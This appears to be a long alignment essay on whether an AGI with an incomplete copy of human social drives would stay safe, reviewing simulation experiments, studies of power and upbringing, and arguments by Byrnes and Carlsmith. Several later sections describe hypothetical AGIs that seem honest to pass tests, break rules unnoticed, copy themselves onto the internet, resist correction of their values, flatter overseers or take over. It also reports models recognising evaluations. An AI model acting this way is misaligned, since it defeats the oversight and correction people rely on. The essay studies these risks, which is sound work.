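*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) casts doubt on the benefits of envy. It tested agents like those of Hughes and colleagues in its own versions of the two games. In Harvest, with seven agents that knew one another's true rewards, the dislike of inequality led the agents to almost stop harvesting or to fine one another, and the group finished with an average of −1,935 points.

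The new experiments mainly tested whether agents could cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and then estimated what it would have received in another agent's position. In one game, at least three of the five agents have to pull a lever to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door when it opens gets 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Some of the agents that valued others' estimated rewards reached the best possible total of 17 points.

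These agents also tolerated some error in their estimates of what others wanted. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the rest, the estimates were wrong, but the agents kept cooperating, and the poorest agent still did better than the poorest agent in a group that knew the true rewards.

In Cleanup, agents that were rewarded for others doing well and had accurate knowledge of one another's rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530. But the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that were penalized for inequality and used estimates of one another's rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but divided both the work and the apples almost equally. A group whose members have something like sympathy can therefore prosper on average and still treat one member terribly if the reward function doesn't penalize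 inequality.

In Harvest, by contrast, a control group of agents that ignored one another scored highest on a measure that combines production and equal sharing. The researchers had only rescaled each of these agents' own rewards. Concern for others therefore doesn't improve the result in every setting.

### How much concern is enough

A missing drive and a weak one can be hard to tell apart. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents cared about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

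Suppose a player gives weight λ to the other's points and 1 − λ to its own, and expects the other to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p + 5λ(1 − p), and defecting is worth 1 + 4p − 5λp. Cooperating is worth more by 5λ − 1 − p, so the player should cooperate only if λ exceeds (1 + p)/5. This threshold is 0.2 if the other player is certain to defect and 0.4 if the other is certain to cooperate, because defecting gains the player more points against a cooperator.

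The simulated agents chose with some randomness, which blurred the threshold. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated when they had the same λ.

| Weight on the other player (λ) | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% |

Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 removed nearly all the cooperation, but halving a weight in the example of the four goods reduced the value by only 4 per cent. The agent in that example could divide its budget and give a neglected good a smaller share. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two choices, and weak concern for the other player usually isn't enough to change which one it prefers. Likewise, an AGI with weak sympathy might be no kinder than one with none when it has to choose between leaving people alone and getting them out of its way.

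Good predictions did not make up for a lack of concern. Agents that modelled their partner in detail but gave its points no weight never cooperated with each other. When agents with the same ability to predict gave their partner's points a weight (λ) of 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But an agent with that much concern kept cooperating when a selfish partner defected, and scored 5 points less than its partner in nearly every round.

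Self-interest could make up for limited concern if the partner retaliated. At a λ of 0.3, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated 47 per cent of the time with a partner that copied its previous move. When the agent also considered the next round, in which the partner would retaliate for a defection, it cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Looking ahead made little difference against partners that did not respond to the agent's behaviour.

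The researchers also tried negative weights, which made the agents want each other to lose points. These spiteful agents defected in every round, and purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds. An observer could not have told a drive with the wrong sign from a missing one. The difference would have appeared only in a game that let agents give up points to hurt each other.

### Why some losses were made up for

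People and voles coped best with a loss when another source of the same motivation remained. Someone who has never felt pain still finds other people's distress upsetting, and a vole without oxytocin receptors presumably has other signals that make a partner rewarding. The selfish possessor in the food-sharing game had no such source, because no part of its reward depended on whether its partner ate, however long it trained.

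Having a deficit from early in life helped only when the developing brain had something else to use instead. It seems to have helped people born without pain, and perhaps the voles. The two patients with early prefrontal damage had just as long to adapt, but their injury affected the process by which people learn values from rewards and punishments, so being injured earlier meant they missed more of that learning.

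Psychopathy is harder to interpret, because most people who have it avoid serious violence but may not have found another way to care about others. They may behave well because they expect retaliation, as the agent did, and that reason disappears when retaliation is no longer possible.

In a partial copy, the number of independent reasons to care about people therefore matters more than the number of brain parts that engineers reproduce. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward might each compensate for the loss of the other in some situations, but none of these experiments gave agents both drives and then removed one. Doing so would test fairly directly, at least in a simulated world, how much each drive can compensate for the other. The test would need to include situations in which nobody could reward or punish the agent for its actions.

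## Power, institutions and upbringing as rival explanations of human decency

Most people, including most people with psychopathy, never seriously harm anyone. This is reassuring about an AGI with an imperfect copy of human drives only if those drives are why people behave well. People also behave well because of police, employers and neighbours, and because they need friends. If those are the main reasons, an AGI with human drives but no need to fear or please anyone could behave much worse than people do.

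### When good behaviour pays

Grace treats incentives as grounds for optimism because they can keep behavior in line with ordinary human values across a wider range of values than humans actually hold. Even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. An AI with values in that wider range might be tolerable for the same reason, although she thinks the range is probably smaller for more capable creatures.

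But if incentives hide the effects of bad values, the good conduct of very different people is weaker evidence that human values can vary widely without harm.

*Alignment is social*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives institutions an even larger role. It describes the basic alignment problem of every society as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In this view, societies settle which behaviour is acceptable, through informal and formal processes, and bring people's behaviour into line with that, rather than giving everyone the same innate preferences. The speaker wants AI agents that are competent at following norms, and juries of humans to oversee them. The abstract gives no estimate of how far good behaviour depends on institutions.

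Institutions and drives overlap as explanations, because institutions depend on people to report crimes, give evidence and serve on juries. Byrnes thinks people bother to enforce norms largely because of Approval Reward.

A simple invented model shows why it is hard to tell the two apart. Suppose that harming someone would gain a person g. They would be caught with probability q and would then lose P. Whether or not anyone found out, their conscience would cost them c. They refrain if

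qP + c > g

Suppose the gain from wrongdoing (g) is 10, the penalty (P) is 200 and the chance of being punished (q) is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is 20, so a person with no conscience (c = 0) refrains, as does a person with a fairly strong one (c = 15). If q falls to 1 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2, and only the person with a conscience refrains. If g then rises to 100, neither person refrains. As an AGI became more capable, q would probably fall and g rise.

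### Experiments that give people power

Corrupt people may be more likely to seek power, so corrupt rulers don't prove that power corrupts. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by assigning power at random.

In the first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school played the role of leader. Each leader decided how to divide points worth money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or take an extra 50, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which cost the followers 180 in total.

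Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table compares how many leaders chose a selfish option. The figures for the first study are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the second come from simple counts.

| Followers | Options | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
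|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made leaders more selfish in both studies, but having more followers did so only in the first.

These results could arise without power changing anyone's character. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness, so a leader might turn down 50 points and accept 150 without becoming any less scrupulous. With three followers, the same total loss was split three ways, which may have seemed less cruel. Neither explanation is very reassuring for AGI designers, because a powerful AGI would have very tempting options and could spread harm thinly over a great many people.

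But a larger reward may not be the whole explanation. Among leaders with one follower in the second study, the share who took just the extra 50 points rose from 24 to 33 per cent when the worse option was available, possibly because taking 50 looked restrained by comparison. There was no such rise among leaders with three followers, and all the groups were small.

Bendahan and colleagues then ran a longer experiment in which 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. The researchers told everyone the result. They then gave some leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with low power never acted selfishly in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent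 of those with high power.

Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality test were less selfish at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them against the effect of power. That effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

The decisions were anonymous, so leaders had no punishment to fear at any level of power, and the experiments don't measure how people change when they stop worrying about being caught. They do show that some people follow the norm without that worry, because 13 of the 67 powerful leaders did so throughout. But the temptation was small, since even the most selfish option paid a leader only $3 more per decision than the default.

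Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can identify their followers. They had left 14 leaders out of the analysis because their sessions were so small that participants could work out who was who. When they put these leaders back in, the fourth option no longer had a statistically significant effect on selfishness. This evidence is slight, and it can't distinguish sympathy for a known person from embarrassment in front of one.

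People are sometimes more generous towards someone who is completely powerless. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can normally reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but they offered more when the other player had no power at all. The paper attributes this to a change in how proposers saw the situation, in which they may have stopped thinking of the other player as an opponent and started to feel responsible for them.

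That would be encouraging if humans were ever helpless before an AGI, but the followers in the leadership games were also helpless, and many leaders took their money. Feeling responsible for the helpless presumably also depends on sympathy or pride, so an AGI with neither might see only that nobody could stop it.

### What history can add

Historical cases involve much higher stakes than laboratory experiments can. In Byrnes's dialogue about power, one speaker cites Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The other replies that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble".

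One leader is weak evidence, and many others became monsters. Most rulers wanted power, so they are not a fair sample of humanity. Hereditary monarchs are a partial exception because they were born into power, but they also had very unusual childhoods.

No human has ever had power that nobody could take away. Even the most powerful rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could desert or overthrow them. So history can show that great power doesn't corrupt everyone, but it can't show what a person, or a copy of one, would do if their power were completely secure.

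### Whether honesty depends on a chance of being caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether an AGI would stay honest and kind once nobody could catch it misbehaving. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that Approval Reward might produce cooperation only among beings of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, but that thought occurs to him only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could come up with lies that nobody could detect, so the thought might never occur to it.

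The optimist replies that pride works without an audience, since people care how they would look even to someone who doesn't exist. The pessimist agrees that this holds in the short term. But he thinks that over time pride needs some contact with real approval and disgrace, because people's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist suggests finding out why people need that contact. The need might depend on an adjustable feature of the brain that engineers could set differently in an AGI.

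The pessimist doubts this because of a dilemma about learning. Suppose an AGI learns its feelings about honesty from a signal that marks which acts are honest. If its feelings keep adjusting to match the signal, they will become wrong when it eventually meets situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the signal is wrong. If the adjustment stops, its feelings will stay the same while its understanding of the world changes, and they may no longer apply to the things they were meant for. Byrnes has no solution, but he leans towards letting the adjustment continue, partly because humans already live this way.

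Byrnes fears being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, so the optimist concludes that Byrnes really fears failing to be honest, which would bother him in private as well. An AGI that feared only exposure would be very dangerous, because it would wait until it had a good enough plan.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. He prefers the "desire-first" route, in which pride in honesty grows out of a dislike of confusion.

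Byrnes's introspection is weak evidence here because he has always lived among people who could catch him, so he can't observe which of his motives would last without them. The leadership experiments are slightly discouraging, since honest people seemed to have no special protection against power. But those leaders chose from a list of permitted options and did not have to lie. The questionnaire also didn't measure how much pride the leaders took in being honest.

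### Raising an AGI like a child

Byrnes's rough formula for an AGI with prosocial values is the right innate social drives plus the right experience. People often suggest relying on experience alone, by raising the AGI in a loving family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end with someone losing a limb. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that if children become kind because their parents are kind, that is because they evolved to respond that way, and programmers would have to build the same response into an AI.

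Children in Romania's orphanages under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu were in the reverse situation. They presumably had normal drives, but the staff who fed them gave them hardly any individual attention. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children, most of them from institutions, whom British families adopted in the early 1990s. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution mostly did as well as children adopted within Britain. Many who had spent longer there had lasting problems, such as overfamiliarity with strangers, autism-like behavior, or difficulty concentrating. At age six, however, children from institutions were not especially prone to conduct problems such as fighting or stealing.

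A randomised trial, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. It assigned half of 136 young children living in institutions to foster families. Years later, the boys assigned to foster care had fewer callous-unemotional traits than those assigned to the usual care. Upbringing can therefore affect how callous a child becomes, even if genes matter a great deal.

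These extreme conditions suggest that social drives need at least some responsive care to develop normally, though they don't show that ordinary differences between families matter nearly as much. A copy of the drives could have a similar requirement, which its designers might not know about.

In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues proposed that engineers first work out how the human social drives operate and install them in an AGI, and that people then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary. He also doubts that it is practical, because the AGI would spend most of its time waiting for slow humans to respond. To save time, people could have ten copies of the AGI each talk to a different person for an hour, and then merge what the copies had learned.

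He would prefer the AGI to learn mainly by watching people, perhaps on video, with a little conversation added, partly because anthropological research found that adults in most cultures do little explicit teaching. But children who learn by watching still have people who hold them, feed them and react to them. The Romanian children could see other people all day but lacked someone who responded to them. An AGI raised mostly on videos would lack this too.

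A good upbringing might also wear off. Byrnes compares an AGI to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and drops whatever habits don't suit them. Because the AGI would keep learning, he expects its drives and the real world to matter more in the long run than its early training. But he allows that people from different cultures often keep different ideas of a good life, and that an AGI might do something irreversible, or modify itself to preserve its early values, before those values could fade.

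Some of the adoptees' problems persisted into adulthood even after many years in good homes, which shows that early experience can have lasting effects. But deprivation may have harmed their growing brains in a way that has no equivalent in software.

### Whether human values would diverge

People who ultimately want very different things might still behave similarly because of laws and upbringing. Carlsmith considers this possibility in his essay *An even deeper atheism* by imagining that one person becomes superintelligent, resolves the conflicts in their values and rearranges the universe to suit those values. If value is fragile, nearly everyone else might find the result as worthless as a universe of paperclips.

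Moral views agree about everyday cases partly because people developed them to fit the same cases. Almost everyone approves of giving to charity and disapproves of stealing from the poor. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral views to train lines that share a route across a city and then end up far apart. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

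It isn't obvious that reflection would lead people back to shared values. Soares expects the first AIs to have messy, inconsistent minds whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this describes humans too. Failed predictions tend to correct people's false beliefs, but they don't correct people's goals in the same way. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which would put them in conflict even if they agreed on what a good life is. Carlsmith considers it convenient to assume that everyone would converge on reflection, and says nobody has yet defended the assumption.

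Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should not trust anyone else, or even their own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion because he guesses that a great many humans would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser, and would not kill everyone along the way. This claim is weaker than saying their values would converge, and he doesn't argue for it at length.

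He also notes that people can normally live together without finding out what their neighbours would do with total power, partly because of checks and balances. This makes alignment look more like a problem of balancing power than of values. But he doesn't think a balance would be enough. If many AIs kept one another in check but none of them cared about people, humans might still all die. Somebody with good values would need enough power to protect what they cared about.

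### Two ways to argue that a copy is safe

According to Byrnes, the easy way to argue that a copy is safe is to predict its behaviour from how people behave. He thinks this works only if the AGI is within the human range in every respect. Otherwise its designers need the hard argument, which depends on a theory of how drives and experience combine. That theory is still missing, and he expects it to fill a textbook.

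The evidence about power and upbringing makes the easy argument even harder to apply, because "every respect" has to include the AGI's circumstances. An AGI with an exact copy of a kind person's drives would still be outside the human range if it grew up without human care or if nobody could stop it from doing what it liked. High intelligence might also take it outside the range. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. He gives the example of two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who seems to have been a good person, and the physicist William Shockley, who Byrnes thinks was not. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to assume it held far beyond human intelligence.

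To support the remaining, hard argument, a theory would have to explain, for example, whether pride in honesty can last when nobody could ever expose a lie, and how much responsive care a mind with social drives needs. Byrnes thinks testing an AGI in isolation and examining its internal workings could provide further evidence, but he doubts they would be enough on their own.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs should be too. But some people are helping to bring one about while others are making things worse. The paper therefore suggests that progress could come from studying differences in human personality, to learn how the strength of innate drives leads to different adult motives, such as respecting other people's preferences or overriding them.

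Carlsmith questions whether an AI's motives need to be human-like. In his view, they only need to lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI gets a dangerous opportunity, however strange its concepts and drives may be. This is a lower standard than copying a human mind, but he acknowledges that an AI might still only pretend to have safe motives, or might find a harmful plan that its principles don't rule out.

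## Whether an imperfect copy could be corrected or kept safe

A missing drive would matter less if someone could notice the gap and fill it before it did much harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete goal can lead to good results if people keep updating it, which gives some reason for hope. Engineers might find the gap by testing the AGI, or the AGI might learn from people what it lacked. It might also behave safely despite the gap.

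### Testing the drives and adjusting them

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a research group already has a working brain-like AGI and can quickly train new ones from scratch, so its programmers could try one reward function, study the result and try another. But he expects other groups to build their own AGI within a year or two, and perhaps within months, so the experiments couldn't go on for long.

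Different errors would need different tests. To find out whether sympathy is missing, engineers could give the AGI a chance to help someone who can't repay it, when it thinks nobody is watching. To measure how strong its sympathy is, they could vary how much it must give up to help. Testing its reactions to dolls and to written reports about people off camera might reveal a drive that responds to the wrong things. A sign error could be harder to spot, because the spiteful agents in Albarracin and colleagues' simulations behaved almost exactly like selfish ones. To detect it, engineers would need to give the AGI a chance to sacrifice something to hurt someone.

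Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, could catch some errors that don't show in behaviour. For example, engineers could check that the concept they had labelled "distress" is active when someone is upset and inactive when someone is content. But an omitted drive leaves nothing in the network to find, so engineers would notice its absence only if they already knew it should be there.

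Rare failures are easy to miss even in an AGI that isn't hiding anything. Suppose it would do something terrible in one situation in 10,000. If engineers tried 1,000 situations at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 30,000 situations, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. These odds assume that the tests resemble the situations the AGI will meet later, which may include technology that doesn't exist yet.

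An AGI could also pass tests by seeming honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier to learn than being honest. Punishing whatever the tests reveal could then teach it mainly to avoid getting caught. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes an AGI in a lab that sometimes breaks the rules in small, deniable ways. When nobody notices, it gets what it wanted and goes uncorrected, so it gradually learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea. Eventually it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering power.

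Tests are weaker evidence still if the AI can recognise them. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic audited its language model Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported signs, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. cheema finds the report's wording confusing and complains that it contains little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute warns more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

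Carlsmith has more faith in searching for situations in which an AI misbehaves, provided it isn't trying to deceive its testers. He points out that evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but testing early humans in well-chosen situations would soon have shown that they didn't value having many descendants for its own sake. He suggests keeping some of the tests out of training, so that a good result remains evidence.

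Byrnes would like a plan that lists its assumptions and has a test for each. The tests would support a theory of how drives become motives, which is the harder of his two ways to argue that a copy is safe. Without such a theory, engineers might see that an AGI was oddly unwilling to share what it knew but not know which drive to add.

### Learning from feedback

People could also correct the AGI as it went along, by telling it which of its actions were good. Byrnes says this would involve both learning facts and acquiring desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, whereas someone who tries a new activity and loves it acquires a desire. An AGI must keep learning facts to be of much use, but programmers could slow or stop changes to its desires once they were happy with them.

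Letting an AGI's desires keep learning from people's labels is unsafe because the AGI will come to exploit mistakes in the labels. Stopping that learning is also unsafe, because the desires will stop matching what the AGI knows. The pessimist made this argument in the dialogue about undetected lies, and Byrnes calls the problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

The danger of stopping is less obvious. Suppose programmers find the concept of human flourishing inside an AGI and make it permanently attractive. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and a strange new situation may fit some of them and clash with others. A person would consider the situation from several angles and notice how each one felt, which in Byrnes's view means repeatedly consulting their innate drives. An AGI without those drives couldn't do that. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike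 every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it had no attraction to.

This suggests that stopping would be riskier with a less complete copy. An AGI with most of the human social drives could rely on them in a new situation, but each missing drive would leave it with less guidance.

A reader of *Perils* argued that Byrnes gave the drives too much credit, because much of morality comes from culture and careful reasoning. For example, few people before the 18th century felt the impartial compassion that utilitarians recommend, but some people now feel it viscerally because they grew up with the idea. If so, an AGI might adopt some human values that its own drives would never have produced. But it would still need a reason to adopt them, and in Byrnes's account people absorb one another's norms largely because of Approval Reward. Culture could therefore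 make up for many gaps in a copy, but probably not for a missing Approval Reward.

The human brain can switch learning on and off instead of learning forever or stopping for good. Byrnes thinks its learned detector of other people updates only when a person is present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but learns nothing from them, so most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends. Engineers could copy this arrangement, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the thought of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm itself, and thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not cure it. A sympathy drive that had fixed on the wrong beings might be just as hard to correct.

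### Whether to lock values in

The "value drift dilemma" is whether designers should lock in any of an AGI's values, even one as basic as the badness of torture. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking values in rules out moral growth and makes the AGI brittle, so it may fail when the world no longer fits the concepts its designers used.

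Byrnes writes that he kept rejecting one approach because of one side of a dilemma, switching to another, and then rejecting that because of the other side. He eventually decided that both dilemmas are unavoidable, and that humanity would face them even if AGI were impossible. He would let the AGI's desires keep changing as it learns, and he likewise leans towards not locking in its values. He also trusts a capable AGI to plan ahead and protect the values it cares about.

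That would help only with values the AGI already had. An AGI that had never cared about play would have no reason to protect play, and its foresight might keep it from ever starting to care.

An AGI with an incomplete copy of human social drives might resist attempts to complete it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and an AGI could similarly avoid any experience that would change its desires. It could also hack its own code to reduce the learning. Byrnes gives the example of a man partway through a long campaign against nuclear weapons, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An AGI with plans for the distant future would usually have the same reason to refuse correction. This is a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in themselves and see them as growing wiser.

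Feedback works best on errors that people can see and describe. People could compensate for some misweighting and mistargeting by telling an AGI that it was too pushy, or that it had ignored someone who needed help. They could also compensate for an omission if they noticed its effects. But if the AGI's desire for approval had the wrong sign, praise would teach it to avoid whatever people had praised.

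### An AGI that defers to people

An AGI would not need to share every human value if it left the important decisions to humans. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Some use the word more broadly, for an AI that wants to help people with whatever they are trying to do. Such an AGI might not enjoy music, but it would learn that people do and take that into account.

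The most hopeful version of the idea, associated with Christiano, is that corrigibility is a "basin of attraction". An AGI that was only roughly corrigible would become more so, just as a ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. It would want its designers to know about its faults, so it would report them and help with the repairs. Each repair would produce a slightly better AGI, which would help with the next one. This would work only if each round of correction removed more error than it added.

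The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue dismisses this as wishful thinking and can't see how it would apply to a brain-like AGI. Mainly, he can't see where the AGI's wish to help would come from. A desire for approval could lead to flattery or brainwashing. Pride in being helpful, though it sounds better, would also lead to flattery, because the AGI would presumably learn what counts as helpful from people, who seldom think it kind to keep arguing with someone who is wrong. An AGI that flatters its designers is unlikely to tell them that they forgot something.

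The optimist replies that a flatterer could still do useful work if people could check the results. The pessimist doubts that any task with checkable results would be enough to protect the world from other groups' AGIs. Byrnes himself says that aiming for corrigibility seems "strictly worse and harder" than his favourite alternative.

That alternative is an AGI that loves working things out and telling people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would discuss with people how to deal with the arrival of superintelligence. Byrnes prefers this plan to the others he has considered, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail. People might not believe what the AGI told them. It would also do the job badly if it cared too little about the future, and might escape and take over the problem itself if it cared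 too much.

He also notes that an AGI that didn't understand what people value might describe their options without mentioning something they cared about a great deal. He hopes that roughly human social drives would prevent this. If they didn't, people could still notice what was missing and ask about it, as long as the AGI was only giving advice, though a very persuasive AGI might talk them out of asking.

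Deference could compensate for many missing or misweighted drives, as long as the drives that produce it were sound. Byrnes thinks engineers could easily choose whom an AGI admires by using software that recognises people in video. If the AGI admired the wrong person, the error would be especially serious because it would take its corrections from that person.

### Safe conduct without human values

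In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe even if its motives are quite unlike ours. He accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile, but he doesn't think anyone should try to build an AI fit to rule the universe. Even an AI with perfect values would presumably take over, because it could do more good that way. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power.

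Refusals of this kind depend on how an agent judges actions, whatever it thinks of their results. A person with a firm rule against lying won't tell a lie today to avoid telling five next week. They rule out the dishonest options and choose among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

Carlsmith thinks such a rule can tolerate more error than a goal can. He compares following the rule to recognising cats in photographs, which is easier to get right than producing the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, so they evidently don't recognise cats the way people do, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

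He then imagines two AIs. One refuses to lie because it values honesty. The other values "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is just as safe if the two concepts also agree whenever it has a chance to do something dangerous. Similarly, two honest friends might disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lie, but each could still trust the other in nearly every real situation.

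An error in the AI's motives is dangerous only if it leads the AI to try to seize power in a situation it actually meets. Carlsmith notes that there are arguments that value is fragile but no comparable argument that corrigibility is. Limiting what the AI can do also helps, because if a takeover would be difficult and might fail, moderate reluctance may be enough to stop the AI from trying.

He leaves several problems open. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take over without lying, and this becomes more likely the more routes to power it has. The same would be true of an AI with flawless human virtues. The refusal also has to be the right strength, since a weak one will give way when the AI has enough to gain by lying, and a very strong one could make the AI too cautious to be useful. The AI's concept of a lie might also stop applying once the AI understood the world differently.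 Byrnes has the same worry about reactions that no longer learn.

Developers also can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from situations in which it had no such chance. An AI that was pretending to be safe would look fine in all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike any in its training. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's intelligence only while it had no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom.

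Much of his optimism comes from language models, which usually behave well in situations their training didn't cover. That is weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, because language models learn human concepts from enormous amounts of human text before anyone trains them to be helpful. Byrnes's AGI might learn similar concepts by watching people, but its motives would come from its reward function.

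This route wouldn't detect errors in a partial copy, but it would make many of them less harmful. An AGI that had no interest in play, felt too little sympathy or cared about dolls could still be safe if it reliably refused to take control away from people. This refusal would restrain even an AGI whose sympathy had the wrong sign, though such an AGI would have strong reason to look for loopholes. The AGI would need a motive for refusing, and Byrnes thinks that in humans the most similar motives, such as pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, grow out of Approval Reward.

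Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on strange motives for long. He calls doing so with a superintelligence extremely scary, and hopes that less capable AIs will first help researchers find a more precise way to shape what an AI wants. In Byrnes's scenario, researchers might have only a few months to find it.
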